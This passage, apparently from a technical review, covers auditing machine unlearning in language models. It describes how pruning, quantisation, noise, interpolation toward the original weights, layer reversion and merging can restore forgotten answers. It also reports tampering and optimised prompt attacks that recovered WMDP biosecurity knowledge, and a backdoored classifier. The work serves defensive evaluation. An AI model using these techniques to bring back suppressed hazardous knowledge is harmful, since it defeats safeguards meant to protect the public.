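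These results also refine the earlier explanation for why 4-bit rounding undoes unlearning. A small update can survive rounding. If a weight changes by a tenth of the gap between permitted values, it has roughly a one-in-ten chance of crossing a rounding boundary, and if it does, it moves by the whole gap, so the average change across billions of weights survives. The update can disappear when training has confined it to weights so close to zero that they all round to the same value.

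Yuan and Yuan also pruned a Gemma 4 model unlearned with NPO on TOFU. With ordinary rounding during training, pruning 20% of the weights raised the answer probability from 47% to 60%, close to the original model's 62%. Only 1.6% of the update survived, so R was about 98%. With stochastic rounding, nearly all of the update survived, and the answer probability rose by only 0.3 points, from 6.2%. However, the first model had forgotten much less than the second before pruning, because most of its weights had stayed frozen during training.

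Pruning can erase ordinary fine-tuning in the same way. When Yuan and Yuan trained a Qwen model to use a fixed refusal message, the message's probability rose from 6% to 91%. Pruning 20% of the weights returned the probability to 6% when the model had been trained with ordinary rounding, but left it at 91% when the model had been trained with stochastic rounding.

In a further experiment, Yuan and Yuan avoided bfloat16 by unlearning Llama-3.2-1B in 32-bit precision. They allowed training to change only 9.3% of the weights, choosing the smallest, the largest or a random selection. After 20% pruning, the answer probability rose by 39.4 points when unlearning had changed only the smallest weights, and by no more than 0.7 points on average in the other two cases. Placing the update on small weights is therefore enough to make it fragile, even in 32-bit precision.

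This result is partly built into the design, as the paper acknowledges, because pruning the smallest fifth of the weights removes nearly every weight that unlearning was allowed to change. The other two cases are more informative. Pruning deleted a fifth of the weights there too, but the answers did not return, so in this model at least, the damage from pruning was not enough to break the suppression.

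### What this could explain in the 8-billion-weight model

About a quarter of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B are below the 0.004 cutoff. If the earlier experiment trained without a master copy at OpenUnlearning's default learning rate of 0.00001, unlearning could have changed only that quarter. Pruning 20% of the weights would then remove about four fifths of the weights that could have changed, and pruning 30% would remove all of them. This would explain why the three methods ended within 0.005 of each other at 30% sparsity.

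It could also account for RMU's low overlap. Its most-changed weights may lie just outside the smallest 10% but within the smallest 20%, so the overlap ratio doesn't count them. At 20% sparsity, a fifth of the movable weights remain, and SimNPO's larger changes to them might be enough to keep suppressing the answers. All this is inference. The write-up confirms that the author used OpenUnlearning but doesn't give the learning rate or the number of GPUs.

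The same explanation should apply less to Zephyr, the model often used with WMDP. In the three layers that Yuan and Yuan updated during unlearning, 80% of the weights were below the cutoff, so most could move. They saw no recovery on the cybersecurity questions after 4-bit rounding. The gains from pruning Zephyr to 50% sparsity may therefore have a different cause.

Location also doesn't fully explain the effect in models where bfloat16 keeps most weights from changing. In one TOFU experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.000014 reduced recovery after 4-bit rounding from 26 to 7 points. More than 99% of the changed weights were still below the cutoff, so the size of the changes must have mattered too.

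The number format may also exaggerate an existing tendency of training to change small weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, showed that these changes affect small weights more often than expected by chance. Separate training runs also tended to change the same weights, but this agreement fell to chance level in layers whose structure the researchers had scrambled. They concluded that the pretrained model steers the updates toward particular weights and that bfloat16 makes the pattern more visible.

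Unlearning seems to have at most a weak tendency to change small weights more often than large ones. In Yuan and Yuan's early-stopped MUSE models, 17.5% of all weights were below the cutoff. These small weights made up 24% of the changed weights when training kept a master copy of the weights, but 99.8% with ordinary bfloat16 rounding, so most of the concentration in the bfloat16 case came from the number format.

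### Restoring the pruned coordinates

Pruning removes part of the update and some of the original weights at the same time. An auditor who has θ_o can separate the two effects by testing four models with the same mask:

| Model | Update at pruned positions | Original values at pruned positions |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned: θ_u | kept | kept |
| Restored: θ_u − (1 − M) ⊙ Δ | removed | kept |
| Damaged: θ_u − (1 − M) ⊙ θ_o | kept | removed |
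| Pruned: M ⊙ θ_u | removed | removed |

The restored model sets the pruned positions back to their original values instead of zero. If it recovers as much as the pruned model, removing the update is enough to explain the recovery. If the damaged model recovers instead, losing the original weights must disrupt the suppression. If the restored model recovers far more than the pruned one, pruning damage was hiding information still present in the weights, which would be especially useful to know for the 1-billion-weight model.

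As a control, the auditor should restore an equal number of randomly chosen positions. Restoring a random 20% leaves 80% of the update on average, so it should act much like moving every weight 20% of the way back to its original value. The random selection adds some scatter, whose effect relative to that of the remaining update is about

(1 − p) / (p · ρ)

Here p is the share of positions that keep their update, and ρ is the ratio of the update's effect on the outputs to the effect of the same changes with random signs. This follows from a formula that Shiromani derived for randomly dropping parts of an update. For one released DPO update, ρ was about 1,000, which gives 0.025% at p = 0.8. If unlearning updates behave similarly, a few random selections should be enough.

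Restoring the small weights could still bring back more answers than restoring random positions because it removes more of the update. In the five-weight example, the two smallest weights held 93% of the update's squared length, whereas a random 40% of positions would hold 40% on average. A second control should therefore restore random positions until they account for the same R. If the answers then return equally well, their return depends only on how much of the update is removed.

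In a related test, Yuan and Yuan rounded an unlearned model to 4 bits and then restored parts of the update that rounding had distorted. They restored either the groups of weights where they could prove that training had trapped the changes near zero, or other groups whose updates had the same total squared length. For NPO, restoring the trapped groups lowered the answer probability from 27.6% to 22.5%, while restoring the others lowered it to 25.5%. For GradDiff, both choices lowered it from 34.9% to about 23%. These results come from one seed and concern rounding, so the pruning version still needs to be run.

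Restoring coordinates shows where the update is, but not why. To test whether the number format is the reason, a developer would unlearn the same model with and without a master copy, adjust the learning rates until both versions forget equally well, and then prune both. An auditor with only the finished weights can at least check whether any weights above the cutoff have changed. Counting unchanged weights is less reliable, because saving a model in bfloat16 also hides small changes. When Shiromani trained a model with a master copy and rounded only the final version, 48% of its weights were identical to their starting values.

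## Interpolating back toward the original model

Restoring only the pruned positions undoes all of the unlearning update at some weights and none of it at the others. Interpolation undoes the same share at every weight, and that share is the dose α. To run the test, the auditor should:

1. Load both models in 32-bit precision and compute Δ = θ_u − θ_o.
2. For α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, build the model θ_u − αΔ.
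3. Measure the forget score and the utility of each model, and plot both against α.
4. Add steps of 0.02 wherever the forget score changes fastest.
5. Repeat the sweep with the retrained model in place of the unlearned one.

Two sweeps of 11 models take 22 evaluations, before any finer steps.

The 32-bit precision in step 1 prevents a rounding artefact that is easy to mistake for a finding. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from one bfloat16 value to the next. If the auditor saves the interpolated models in bfloat16, this weight rounds to its unlearned value when α is below 0.5 and to its original value when α is above 0.5. If most of the changed weights moved by this amount, the forgotten answers would all return at α = 0.5 purely because of the storage format.

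The auditor can also test points slightly beyond both ends. At α = −0.2, the model has 120% of the update applied, which shows whether more of the same change would deepen the forgetting or only lower utility. At α = 1.2, the model is slightly past the original, in the direction opposite to unlearning. If the answer probability there exceeds the original model's, the direction of Δ probably affects how readily the model gives these answers in general, not only whether unlearning blocks them.

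### The dose that gives half recovery

A convenient summary of the curve is α50, the smallest α at which the recovery fraction reaches 50%. If recovery is 38% at α = 0.3 and 62% at α = 0.4, a straight line between the two points gives an α50 of 0.35.

Because α is a fraction of each model's own update, α50 values from different models can't be compared as distances. A model with an α50 of 0.2 and an update of length 2.2 has to move 0.44 to recover half of what it lost, while a model with an α50 of 0.4 and an update of length 1 has to move only 0.40. The auditor should therefore report the length of Δ alongside α50, and also which score was used, since the choice of score can change α50 a great deal.

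### How a smooth change can look like a switch

Suppose a single token names Carmen Montenegro's genre, and the model gives it probability p. The token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are negative when p is below 0.5 and positive when it is above. Suppose also that the log-odds rise in a straight line from −3.5 in the unlearned model to 4.8 in the original. The last column of the table gives the probability of producing a whole five-token name if each token has the probability in the third column when the tokens before it are correct.

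| α | Log-odds | Probability of one token | Probability of a five-token name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.50 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | −1.84 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | −0.18 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 1.48 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 3.14 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 4.80 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The log-odds increase by 1.66 at every step, but the probability of the single token rises from 0.14 to 0.81 between α = 0.2 and α = 0.6 and hardly changes near the ends. Someone who saw only the probabilities might conclude that a mechanism had switched off at about α = 0.4. The five-token name seems to switch later, with an α50 of 0.64 compared with 0.43 for the single token, although both come from the same weights.

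A roughly straight line is what one would expect for a small update. Each logit then changes almost in proportion to α:

z_k(θ_u − αΔ) ≈ z_k(θ_u) − α ∇z_k·Δ

where z_k is the logit of token k. If only two tokens have any real chance of appearing, the log-odds are simply the difference between their logits, so they change in a straight line too. With more competitors the line can bend, but only in one direction. The log-odds are then

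z_correct − log Σ e^(z_k)

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. When every logit is linear in α, this expression is concave, which means that its slope can only stay the same or decrease as α rises. A log-odds curve that starts flat and then steepens therefore can't come from logits that change in proportion to α. That shape is better evidence of a genuine threshold than a steep probability curve.

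This is the main reason to plot log-odds as well as probability. The auditor should compute the log-odds for each token that states a fact, feeding the model the correct answer, and then average them. An average of concave curves is also concave, but the log-odds of an average probability may not be.

A straight log-odds line also makes α50 predictable from the two ends. If the log-odds run from a to b, both far from zero, half recovery comes roughly where they cross zero:

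α50 ≈ −a/(b − a)

For the single token this gives 3.5/8.3, or 0.42. If longer unlearning had pushed the starting log-odds down to −8, α50 would be about 0.62. So a higher α50 may only reflect a lower starting point.

Averaging over many questions can have the opposite effect and make abrupt changes look gradual. If each of 400 answers returned abruptly, but at values of α spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, average accuracy would rise linearly over that range. Plotting a few questions individually can help reveal this.

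### Linear connectivity

None of this can be interpreted if the models halfway along the line are broken. Two models are linearly connected if performance stays good all along the straight line between them. Formally, for every t from 0 to 1,

L((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) ≤ (1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂)

so the loss on the way is never higher than the weighted average of the losses at the ends. A rise above that is called a barrier. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, measure its height from the worse of the two endpoints.

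Between an unlearned model and its original, the barrier test applies to the retain set and general utility, since the forget score has to change. Suppose utility is 0.60 in the unlearned model, 0.65 in the original and 0.35 halfway between them. The barrier, measured from the lower endpoint, is then 0.25. A low answer probability at α = 0.5 may therefore come from damage to the model rather than successful unlearning, so an α50 from this curve means little.

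Barriers should be uncommon here because Δ is so small. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) argues similarly that image generators unlearned from the same checkpoint should share a low-loss region, so merging them should preserve utility.

Image classifiers provide the clearest examples of both outcomes. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made small classifiers forget unusual pictures of aeroplanes, then measured accuracy along the line from the original model to each unlearned one. They found no barrier for SCRUB, a method whose forgetting was easily reversed by further training. They found a barrier for methods that resisted relearning somewhat better, and for a model retrained from scratch.

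A barrier is still not a reliable sign of deep forgetting. Siddiqui and colleagues also trained a model to have high loss at the midpoint, and it resisted relearning less well than models they had pushed further from the original. They judged the distance between the weights to be a better predictor of resistance to relearning than the barrier.

A barrier between the model retrained from scratch and the original would affect step 5 of the procedure. If the models on the line between them are broken, the control sweep will show little recovery regardless of what information the retrained model contains. TOFU's retrained and original models start from the same pretrained weights, which makes a barrier less likely, but the auditor should plot utility for the control as well.

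### Paths between unlearned language models

Cheng and Amiri ran the largest study of such paths in language models. They used TOFU, MUSE and the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and unlearned with GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and gradient ascent, which raises the forget loss without protecting the retain set. Most of their paths connect two unlearned models that came from the same original, and so do not pass through the original at all. Some are straight. Others follow a quadratic curve

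(1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

where training chooses the middle model θ₁₂ to keep performance good along the way. They evaluated 16 evenly spaced points on each path.

A smooth path between two unlearned models does not show that they forgot well. On MUSE, the paths between two NPO models or two SimNPO models with different random seeds were smooth, and both forgetting and knowledge of the retain set stayed steady along them. For the other methods, smooth paths sometimes connected models that had not unlearned well. The highest barrier in the forget-set scores was 18.1 with a 1-billion-weight model and a forget set of 1%. It was zero with 8 billion weights and a forget set of 10%, but the unlearning was also worse.

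Differences in training raised the barriers. The highest barrier averaged 3.0 when only the seed differed, 8.8 when only one model had seen its training examples in a planned order, and 8.1 when only one had used a second-order optimiser, which takes the curvature of the loss into account.

One result shows why relying on a single score is risky. Recitation, question answering and retain-set knowledge barely changed along a path between two RMU models on MUSE, but the score for signs of training on the forget set swung between −100 and +100.

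In the experiment relevant to an audit, Cheng and Amiri moved in a straight line from the original model to the unlearned one. Their curves appear to be the only ones of this kind published for unlearned language models. They measured t from the original, so their t is 1 − α. The model stayed close to the original for much of the way, and strong forgetting appeared only near certain points. A partial step back from the unlearned model can therefore restore most of what it had lost.

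They also found that on MUSE the model stopped reciting the text before it stopped answering questions about it, which they describe as suppressing first and unlearning later. The table above suggests that the explanation may be simpler. Reciting a passage requires many more correct tokens in a row than giving a short answer, so recitation would fail first even if every token's log-odds fell in a straight line.

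A similar problem affects Cheng and Amiri's finding that the overlap between the model's wording and the forgotten answers improves earlier than forget quality, which is the p-value of a test comparing the unlearned model's scores with the retrained model's. This p-value stays near zero until the two distributions are close, then rises quickly. With 400 questions per model, a largest gap of 0.3 between the cumulative distributions gives a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Reducing the gap to 0.1 raises the p-value only to 0.04, but reducing it to 0.05 raises the p-value to 0.70. Forget quality would therefore improve late and suddenly even if the two distributions converged at a steady rate. Measuring log-odds along the same line could show whether any real threshold remains.

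Cheng and Amiri also interpolated along straight paths from the retrained model to unlearned models. For most methods, forgetting scores did not change smoothly along the path, even when the models at the two ends had similar utility. NPO was the exception. Cheng and Amiri infer that most methods reach their results by a different mechanism from retraining.

### Curved paths and task vectors

*Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (Shi and Wang, 2026; first released in 2025) uses a curved path to produce better unlearned models. Its method is abbreviated MCU, as is Cheng and Amiri's framework. The curve runs from the original model to an already unlearned one, the same endpoints as in an audit, but it bends through a third model that Shi and Wang train on both the forget and retain sets. Models along the curve have therefore received further unlearning, so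 it isn't a perturbation test.

In the experiments, the best models always lay in the last quarter of the curve, nearest the unlearned end. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, choosing a point on the curve reduced the gap to the retrained model, averaged over four measures of forgetting, accuracy and privacy, from 2.97 to 1.00 percentage points. All the experiments, including a comparison with straight-line interpolation, used image classifiers, so they provide no reference values for language models.

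An older unlearning method already moves along the audit's straight line. In task-vector negation, which *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) describes, the developer trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, and the resulting weight change is the task vector τ. Subtracting it from the original gives

θ_u = θ_o − λτ

where the scaling coefficient λ sets how strongly the model forgets. The unlearning update is then −λτ, and interpolating back by α gives θ_o − (1 − α)λτ. If λ is 1, the model at α = 0.3 is exactly the one the developer would have obtained with λ = 0.7. A developer who tried a range of coefficients has already measured the interpolation curve, and an auditor can simply ask for it.

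Finding a good coefficient is difficult. When Shi and Wang tried to make image classifiers forget a whole class this way, even extensive tuning produced either too little forgetting or too much. They attribute this to weight entanglement, meaning that the task vector also changes how the model handles data it should remember. A steep curve would make tuning harder still, because only a narrow range of λ would then give an intermediate amount of forgetting.

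### Reverting one layer or one module at a time

Interpolating the whole model shows how much of the update has to go, but not which part of it. To find out, the auditor can revert a selected part:

θ_u − α(S ⊙ Δ)

S is 1 for the weights in the chosen layer or module and 0 elsewhere. Setting α = 1 fully restores those weights to their original values. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so reverting each in turn takes 32 evaluations. RMU updates three layers, so the auditor can test all eight combinations of reverted and unreverted layers.

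In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) used DPO and GradDiff to make LLaMA2-7B and OLMo-7B each forget ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter. They then restored the original MLP down-projections, which many researchers think store facts, in five neighbouring layers at a time. They measured recovery by comparing the model's logits with the original's, on a scale from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (an exact match). The score stayed below 0.001 whichever layers they restored.

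When Hong and colleagues instead copied the original model's activations into the unlearned model at the inputs to the down-projections, doing so in the last two or three layers was enough to raise the score to 0.8 or more. They conclude that unlearning leaves the stored facts intact and changes how the model retrieves them.

Neither half of the experiment quite establishes this. Activations from the original model may already contain information that its earlier layers retrieved. Restoring the down-projections could fail because unlearning had not changed them in any way that mattered, or because it had, but its changes elsewhere were enough to block the answers.

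Reverting everything except the down-projections would separate the two cases. If the answers about Montenegro then return in full, the changes to the down-projections were not suppressing them. If the answers do not return, those changes are sufficient to suppress them. An auditor who reverts one part at a time should always run this reverse test too, because unlearning may have blocked an answer in two places, and reverting only one of them would then recover nothing.

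The effects of restoring modules separately may not sum to the effect of restoring them together. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) took a model that handles images and text and gave it weights from a copy fine-tuned to recognise particular people. Transplanting only the MLP weights achieved about 80% of the effect of transplanting both MLP and attention weights, and transplanting only the attention weights achieved 58%. These percentages sum to more than 100% because the two contributions overlap.

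The receiving model in that experiment had never learned the identities, so the transplanted weights must have supplied them. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) warns that activations copied from an original model into an unlearned one can also supply the knowledge being tested for.

Layers also differ in how much unlearning changed them. Reverting layer 12 may recover more than reverting layer 20 only because unlearning changed layer 12 more. Reporting each layer's share of the squared length of Δ makes the comparison fairer.

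### Merging with a related model

Interpolation can also happen by accident. People who work with open-weight models often average the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same parent, hoping to combine their strengths. Suppose someone merges the unlearned model with a relative that never underwent unlearning, such as a version of the original that its owner fine-tuned for arithmetic. If the relative's weights are θ_o + δ and it gets a share w of the average, the result is

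(1 − w)θ_u + w(θ_o + δ) = θ_u − wΔ + wδ

This is the interpolated model at α = w, plus a share of whatever the relative learned. An equal merge therefore removes half of the unlearning update. In the single-token example, removing half would raise the probability of Montenegro's genre from 0.03 to 0.66, unless δ changed the result.

Merging several unlearned models has the same effect. If a developer handles five removal requests separately and takes a plain average of the five models, each update keeps a fifth of its strength, equivalent to α = 0.8 for that request. Practical merging methods may reduce this dilution, for instance by keeping only the largest changes from each model before averaging, as in the text-to-image study. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) merges two complementary unlearned language models and reports a good balance between forgetting and preserved knowledge,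 so merging doesn't have to undo the forgetting.

There seems to be no published test of merging an unlearned language model with a related model that kept the knowledge. In research on ordinary merging, *Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023) found that merging language models strengthens knowledge they share and usually loses knowledge that only one of them has. This gives some reason to expect the forgotten facts to stay hidden.

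Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, found the same in image classifiers. They trained models to use small coloured or patterned patches as clues to the right label. Each model scored above 98.5% with its own type of patch, but this accuracy fell steeply as they moved its weights toward those of a model trained on the other type. Accuracy on ordinary images, which both models could classify, held steady or improved.

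The drop can be complete by the halfway point. In *Cheap Forgetting*, Pandey fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on text containing 100 planted 16-digit strings, then interpolated between the fine-tuned model and its base. The fine-tuned model reproduced 97% of the strings, and the midpoint model reproduced none. Long strings make the drop look steeper, as the five-token name did, because every digit must be right. A model that got each next digit right with probability 0.8 would produce all 16 less than 3% of the time.

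These results apply to an unlearned model only if it no longer has the knowledge. Pandey's base model had never seen the strings, but an unlearned model may still hold the facts without expressing them, in which case both models being merged contain them. Testing this on TOFU would take little compute. A tester could fine-tune the original model on arithmetic, then average it in equal parts with the unlearned model and, separately, with the retrained model. If the first merge produced Montenegro's genre much more often than the second, people who merge unlearned models would face a real risk of bringing the facts back.

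## What the curves show about how fragile the forgetting is

An auditor must decide from the curves whether the forgetting is fragile, which can mean three things. A low dose of noise, pruning or interpolation may be enough to bring the answers back. The answers may come back while the model is still useful, whatever the dose. Or the unlearned model may give more of the forgotten answers than the retrained model does after the same disturbance.

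A model can be fragile in one sense but not another. Suppose noise at σ = 0.0003 restores half of what a model had forgotten about Carmen Montenegro, but its utility had already dropped below the floor at σ = 0.0002. Little noise was needed, but the result is not a usable model that knows her genre. Suppose a second model recovers the answers only at σ = 0.003 but stays useful up to σ = 0.005. An attacker then gets both the facts and a usable model. In a third model, slight noise raises the answer probability from 0.02 to 0.12 without reducing utility. If the retrained model with the same noise also scores 0.12, the noise has only reversed unlearning that went too far and has not recovered any forgotten knowledge.

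Whether a dose counts as low depends on how much people ordinarily change a model's weights, for example by compressing them to 4 bits. If that compression rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values from −0.05 to 0.05, neighbouring values are 0.0067 apart, and rounding moves a typical weight by about 0.0019. Noise with σ below about 0.002 therefore disturbs the weights less than 4-bit compression does.

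Siddiqui and colleagues trained their unlearned image classifiers further on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at 50%. Only this comparison with the retrained model is evidence of whether the information was still there. Without it, one could argue that the extra training had simply made the classifiers better at recognising aeroplanes.

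A single retrained model is a weak reference, because its scores vary with the random seed. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, compare unlearned image classifiers with a band of several retrained ones. They also show that retraining can be a misleading reference when some of the data to be forgotten stays in the training set. They hid a backdoor in a classifier, so that a visual trigger made it choose the attacker's label, and assumed that the developer had found only 10% of the images that taught it to do this. Retraining without those images left the trigger working 76% to 100% of the time, because the other 90% were still in the training data. TOFU avoids this problem because its retain set has no facts about the forgotten authors, but a retain set of web text might contain some.

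### Four common shapes

A flat curve shows that the disturbance did not bring the answers back at the tested doses. It is informative only if the doses go high enough for utility to start falling. Otherwise, the auditor may have disturbed the model too little.

A gradual rise in mean recovery under weight noise is hard to interpret. A mean of 30% could come from twenty noise draws that each restore 30% of the forgotten answers, or from six that restore all of them and fourteen that restore none. Plotting each draw separately distinguishes the two cases. The gradual curves in *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models* are also hard to interpret, but because their aggregate score falls when utility does as well.

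In a threshold curve, recovery is near zero up to some dose and then jumps. The RMU model in *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* went from 6% recovery at 10% sparsity to 97% at 20%. The author tested nothing in between, so the forgetting could have failed at 11% or at 19%. The curve still supports the practical conclusion that this model's forgetting survives 10% pruning but not 20%. It is weaker evidence that a single mechanism switched off, because a steady change in log-odds can produce an equally steep rise in probability.

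Some curves peak and then collapse, like the one for the small NPO model in *Does routine compression undo LLM unlearning*. The collapse reflects damage to the model, not renewed forgetting. The peak probably understates how much the weights contained, since the model is usually somewhat damaged by then.

### Why the answers must have been in the weights

The case for treating recovery under noise or pruning as evidence of surviving information has four premises:

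1. The tester chose the noise or the pruning mask without using the answers.
2. A change chosen that way cannot add information about the answers to the weights.
3. The disturbed model gives many specific answers that a model without the facts would almost never guess.
4. Nothing else in the test supplied those answers.

If all four hold, the unlearned weights already contained the information.

The first premise is easy to check. Random noise contains no information about Montenegro, and a magnitude mask depends only on the weights. A Wanda mask also depends on the calibration text, so the premise holds for Wanda only if that text does not contain the answers.

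The second is a theorem, the data-processing inequality. Let A be the list of forgotten answers, treated as unknown in advance, and let I(A; θ) be the number of bits that the weights θ reveal about A. Then

I(A; θ_u + σε) ≤ I(A; θ_u)

and the same holds for the pruned weights M ⊙ θ_u. Noise can destroy information or make it easier to express, but it cannot create any.

For the third premise, the auditor can count the bits that came back. For each question, let p be the probability the disturbed model gives to the whole fact (her genre, say, or the title of a book) after the ordinary wording that leads up to it. Let r be the retrained model's probability for the same fact. The total is

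b = Σ log₂(p / r)

If the retrained model gives a book title a probability of 0.001 and the disturbed model gives it 0.5, that question contributes about 9 bits. Forty such questions contribute about 359 bits, if the rest stay the same.

The obvious objection is selection. A tester who tries 500 disturbed models and reports the best one has used the answers to choose it, so some information has come in from outside. But picking one item out of N conveys at most log₂ N bits:

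I(A; chosen model) ≤ I(A; θ_u) + log₂ N

For N = 500, this adds just under 9 bits, enough to identify one title from a list of 500. If 500 models guessed at random on 1,300 four-option multiple-choice questions, the best would score just under 29%.

The count b also gives a significance test. If r fairly describes how guessable the answers are, a disturbed model with no further knowledge reaches b bits with a probability of at most 2^(−b). For the best of N models, the limit is N · 2^(−b). One title recovered in 500 attempts gives a limit of 1, which is no evidence. Forty titles give a limit so small that luck is not a plausible explanation. N has to include every model the tester tried, and 25 seeds at five noise levels on four choices of layers already make 500.

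The fourth premise fails more often than one might expect. The published prompt attack that Feng and colleagues tested on WMDP uses an optimised string of 100 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the string can hold about 1,500 bits. They estimated that the attack's accuracy of nearly 55% on about 1,300 biosecurity questions requires 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers. That estimate is too high because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. About 0.29 bits per question, or 380 bits in all, would be enough, which strengthens their warning that the string could contain the answers.

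Capacity is only an upper limit. The attackers had optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, so information about the others could have come only from the models they used in the search. To test whether this can happen, Feng and colleagues overfitted a small Llama model to the test questions, then used seven of those questions to optimise a string on the overfitted model. The string raised the accuracy of the ordinary model, which had not trained on the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They read this as injected knowledge, although the string might also have helped the model use information already in its weights. They recommend that evaluators report an injection budget, the amount of information a test could have put into the model. For random noise, the budget is log₂ N.

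Even if all four premises hold, the facts may not have survived unlearning. GradDiff and NPO train on the correct answers to make them unlikely, so the update could add information about them to the weights. To check, a developer can apply the same unlearning to the retrained model, which never knew the facts, and then disturb the result. If that model then gives Montenegro's genre, the information must have come from unlearning.

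### Why the argument fails for interpolation

Interpolation breaks the first premise, because it mixes in the original weights, which contain the answers. A small α does not help. Anyone who has θ_u and the interpolated weights θ_α can work out the original exactly:

θ_o = (θ_α − (1 − α)θ_u) / α

At α = 0.01, all the information in the original model is available again, except what is lost to rounding, whether or not the model can use it. Restoring the original values at the pruned positions has the same drawback on a smaller scale.

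The interpolation curve measures how much of the unlearning update one must undo before the answers return. An α50 of 0.2 could mean that θ_u still stored the facts and only weakly suppressed them, or that the original weights supplied them again once a fifth of the update was undone. Both explanations fit what Cheng and Amiri found by interpolating linearly between original and unlearned models.

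Moving the retrained model toward θ_o by the same fraction provides a partial control. If the retrained model gives none of the forgotten answers at α = 0.2 while the unlearned model recovers half of them, the original model's contribution probably does not explain the recovery by itself. The comparison isn't decisive, because the two models start at different distances from θ_o. If noise or pruning also restores the answers, that is better evidence that they were still in θ_u.

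### Why a flat curve does not prove removal

When many answers return after a disturbance, this shows that the weights still contained them. Their failure to return doesn't show that they are gone, because the weights may still contain them in a form that the disturbance did not release.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a general version of this for tests that use only a model's outputs. For any model, they construct another with identical outputs whose hidden layer also holds every feature of the original model, connected to the output by weights of zero. No score based on outputs can distinguish the two. The same construction would probably also defeat tests based on pruning or noise. Pruning leaves the zero weights at zero, and noise makes them random, which scrambles the stored features before they reach the output. The curve would show damage but no recovered answers, even though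 the original's features are all still in the model.

Training can rebuild such connections. In the backdoor experiment, editing the classifier's last layer cut the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, and one to ten training steps brought it back. In the main example, this took a single step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images. The same step on a clean model left the trigger's success rate near zero.

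Results on language models are similar. Deeb and Roger, who recovered most of the forgotten facts by training on other facts, also found signs that forgetting looks more robust when the facts came from fine-tuning than when they came from pretraining. A model learns about TOFU's fictional authors only in fine-tuning, so a flat curve on TOFU may overstate how robustly a method removes knowledge learned from the web. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, the study of WMDP checkpoints discussed earlier, found that training on school maths problems raised biosecurity accuracy for five of six unlearning methods. Only GradDiff's gain came with the general improvement described in that discussion.

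Whether a model appears to recover forgotten material can depend on the choice of disturbance. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) retrained unlearned TOFU models on harmless text that resembled the forgotten material in either topic or sentence structure. When the models had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, text on a related topic recovered nothing, however long the training, while text with similar structure restored the forgotten keywords within a few updates. An auditor who tried only the topical text would have seen a flat curve and wrongly concluded that the forgetting was robust.

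*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines why training on unrelated material restores erased knowledge. Erasure might be so shallow that any small change to the weights undoes it, or the training might specifically reverse it. The experiment erased one logical clause from a network that had learned several, trained the network on the others, and compared how erasure and the later training changed the weights. The later training consistently moved the weights parallel to the path that erasure had taken, so random drift is a poor explanation for the recovery. If language models behave similarly, adding noise will fail to restore much of the knowledge that training restores, because noise hardly moves the weights along that path.

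### Pruning as a predictor of other attacks

A flat pruning curve cannot prove removal, but it may predict how well a model resists other attacks. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget WMDP's biosecurity material, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added one publicly released model, for a total of 65 models.

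They then tried eleven ways of getting the knowledge back. Five changed only the prompt: two gradient-guided searches for adversarial text, a search guided by how natural the text is, a language model that rewrote its own attack, and a handwritten prompt. The other six tampered with the model. Two altered its internal activations, one pruned it with Wanda, and three fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text or biology papers.

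The table shows biosecurity accuracy for the best checkpoint of each method, before any attack and after the most successful attack of each kind.

| Method | How it makes the model forget | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| GradDiff | raises the forget loss | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | misdirects activations | 26% | 34% | 57% |
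| RMU + LAT | RMU, trained against attacks on activations | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | makes activations resemble noise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | imitates a model ignorant of the topic | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | turns activations at right angles to the originals | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | projects out directions the topic relies on | 31% | 32% | 64% |

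Tampering recovered between 31 and 47 percentage points from every method that had kept the model useful. TAR resisted tampering best, but it had ruined the model's fluency. Its model scored 0.12 on a test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original. GradDiff damaged the model just as badly but did not withstand tampering.

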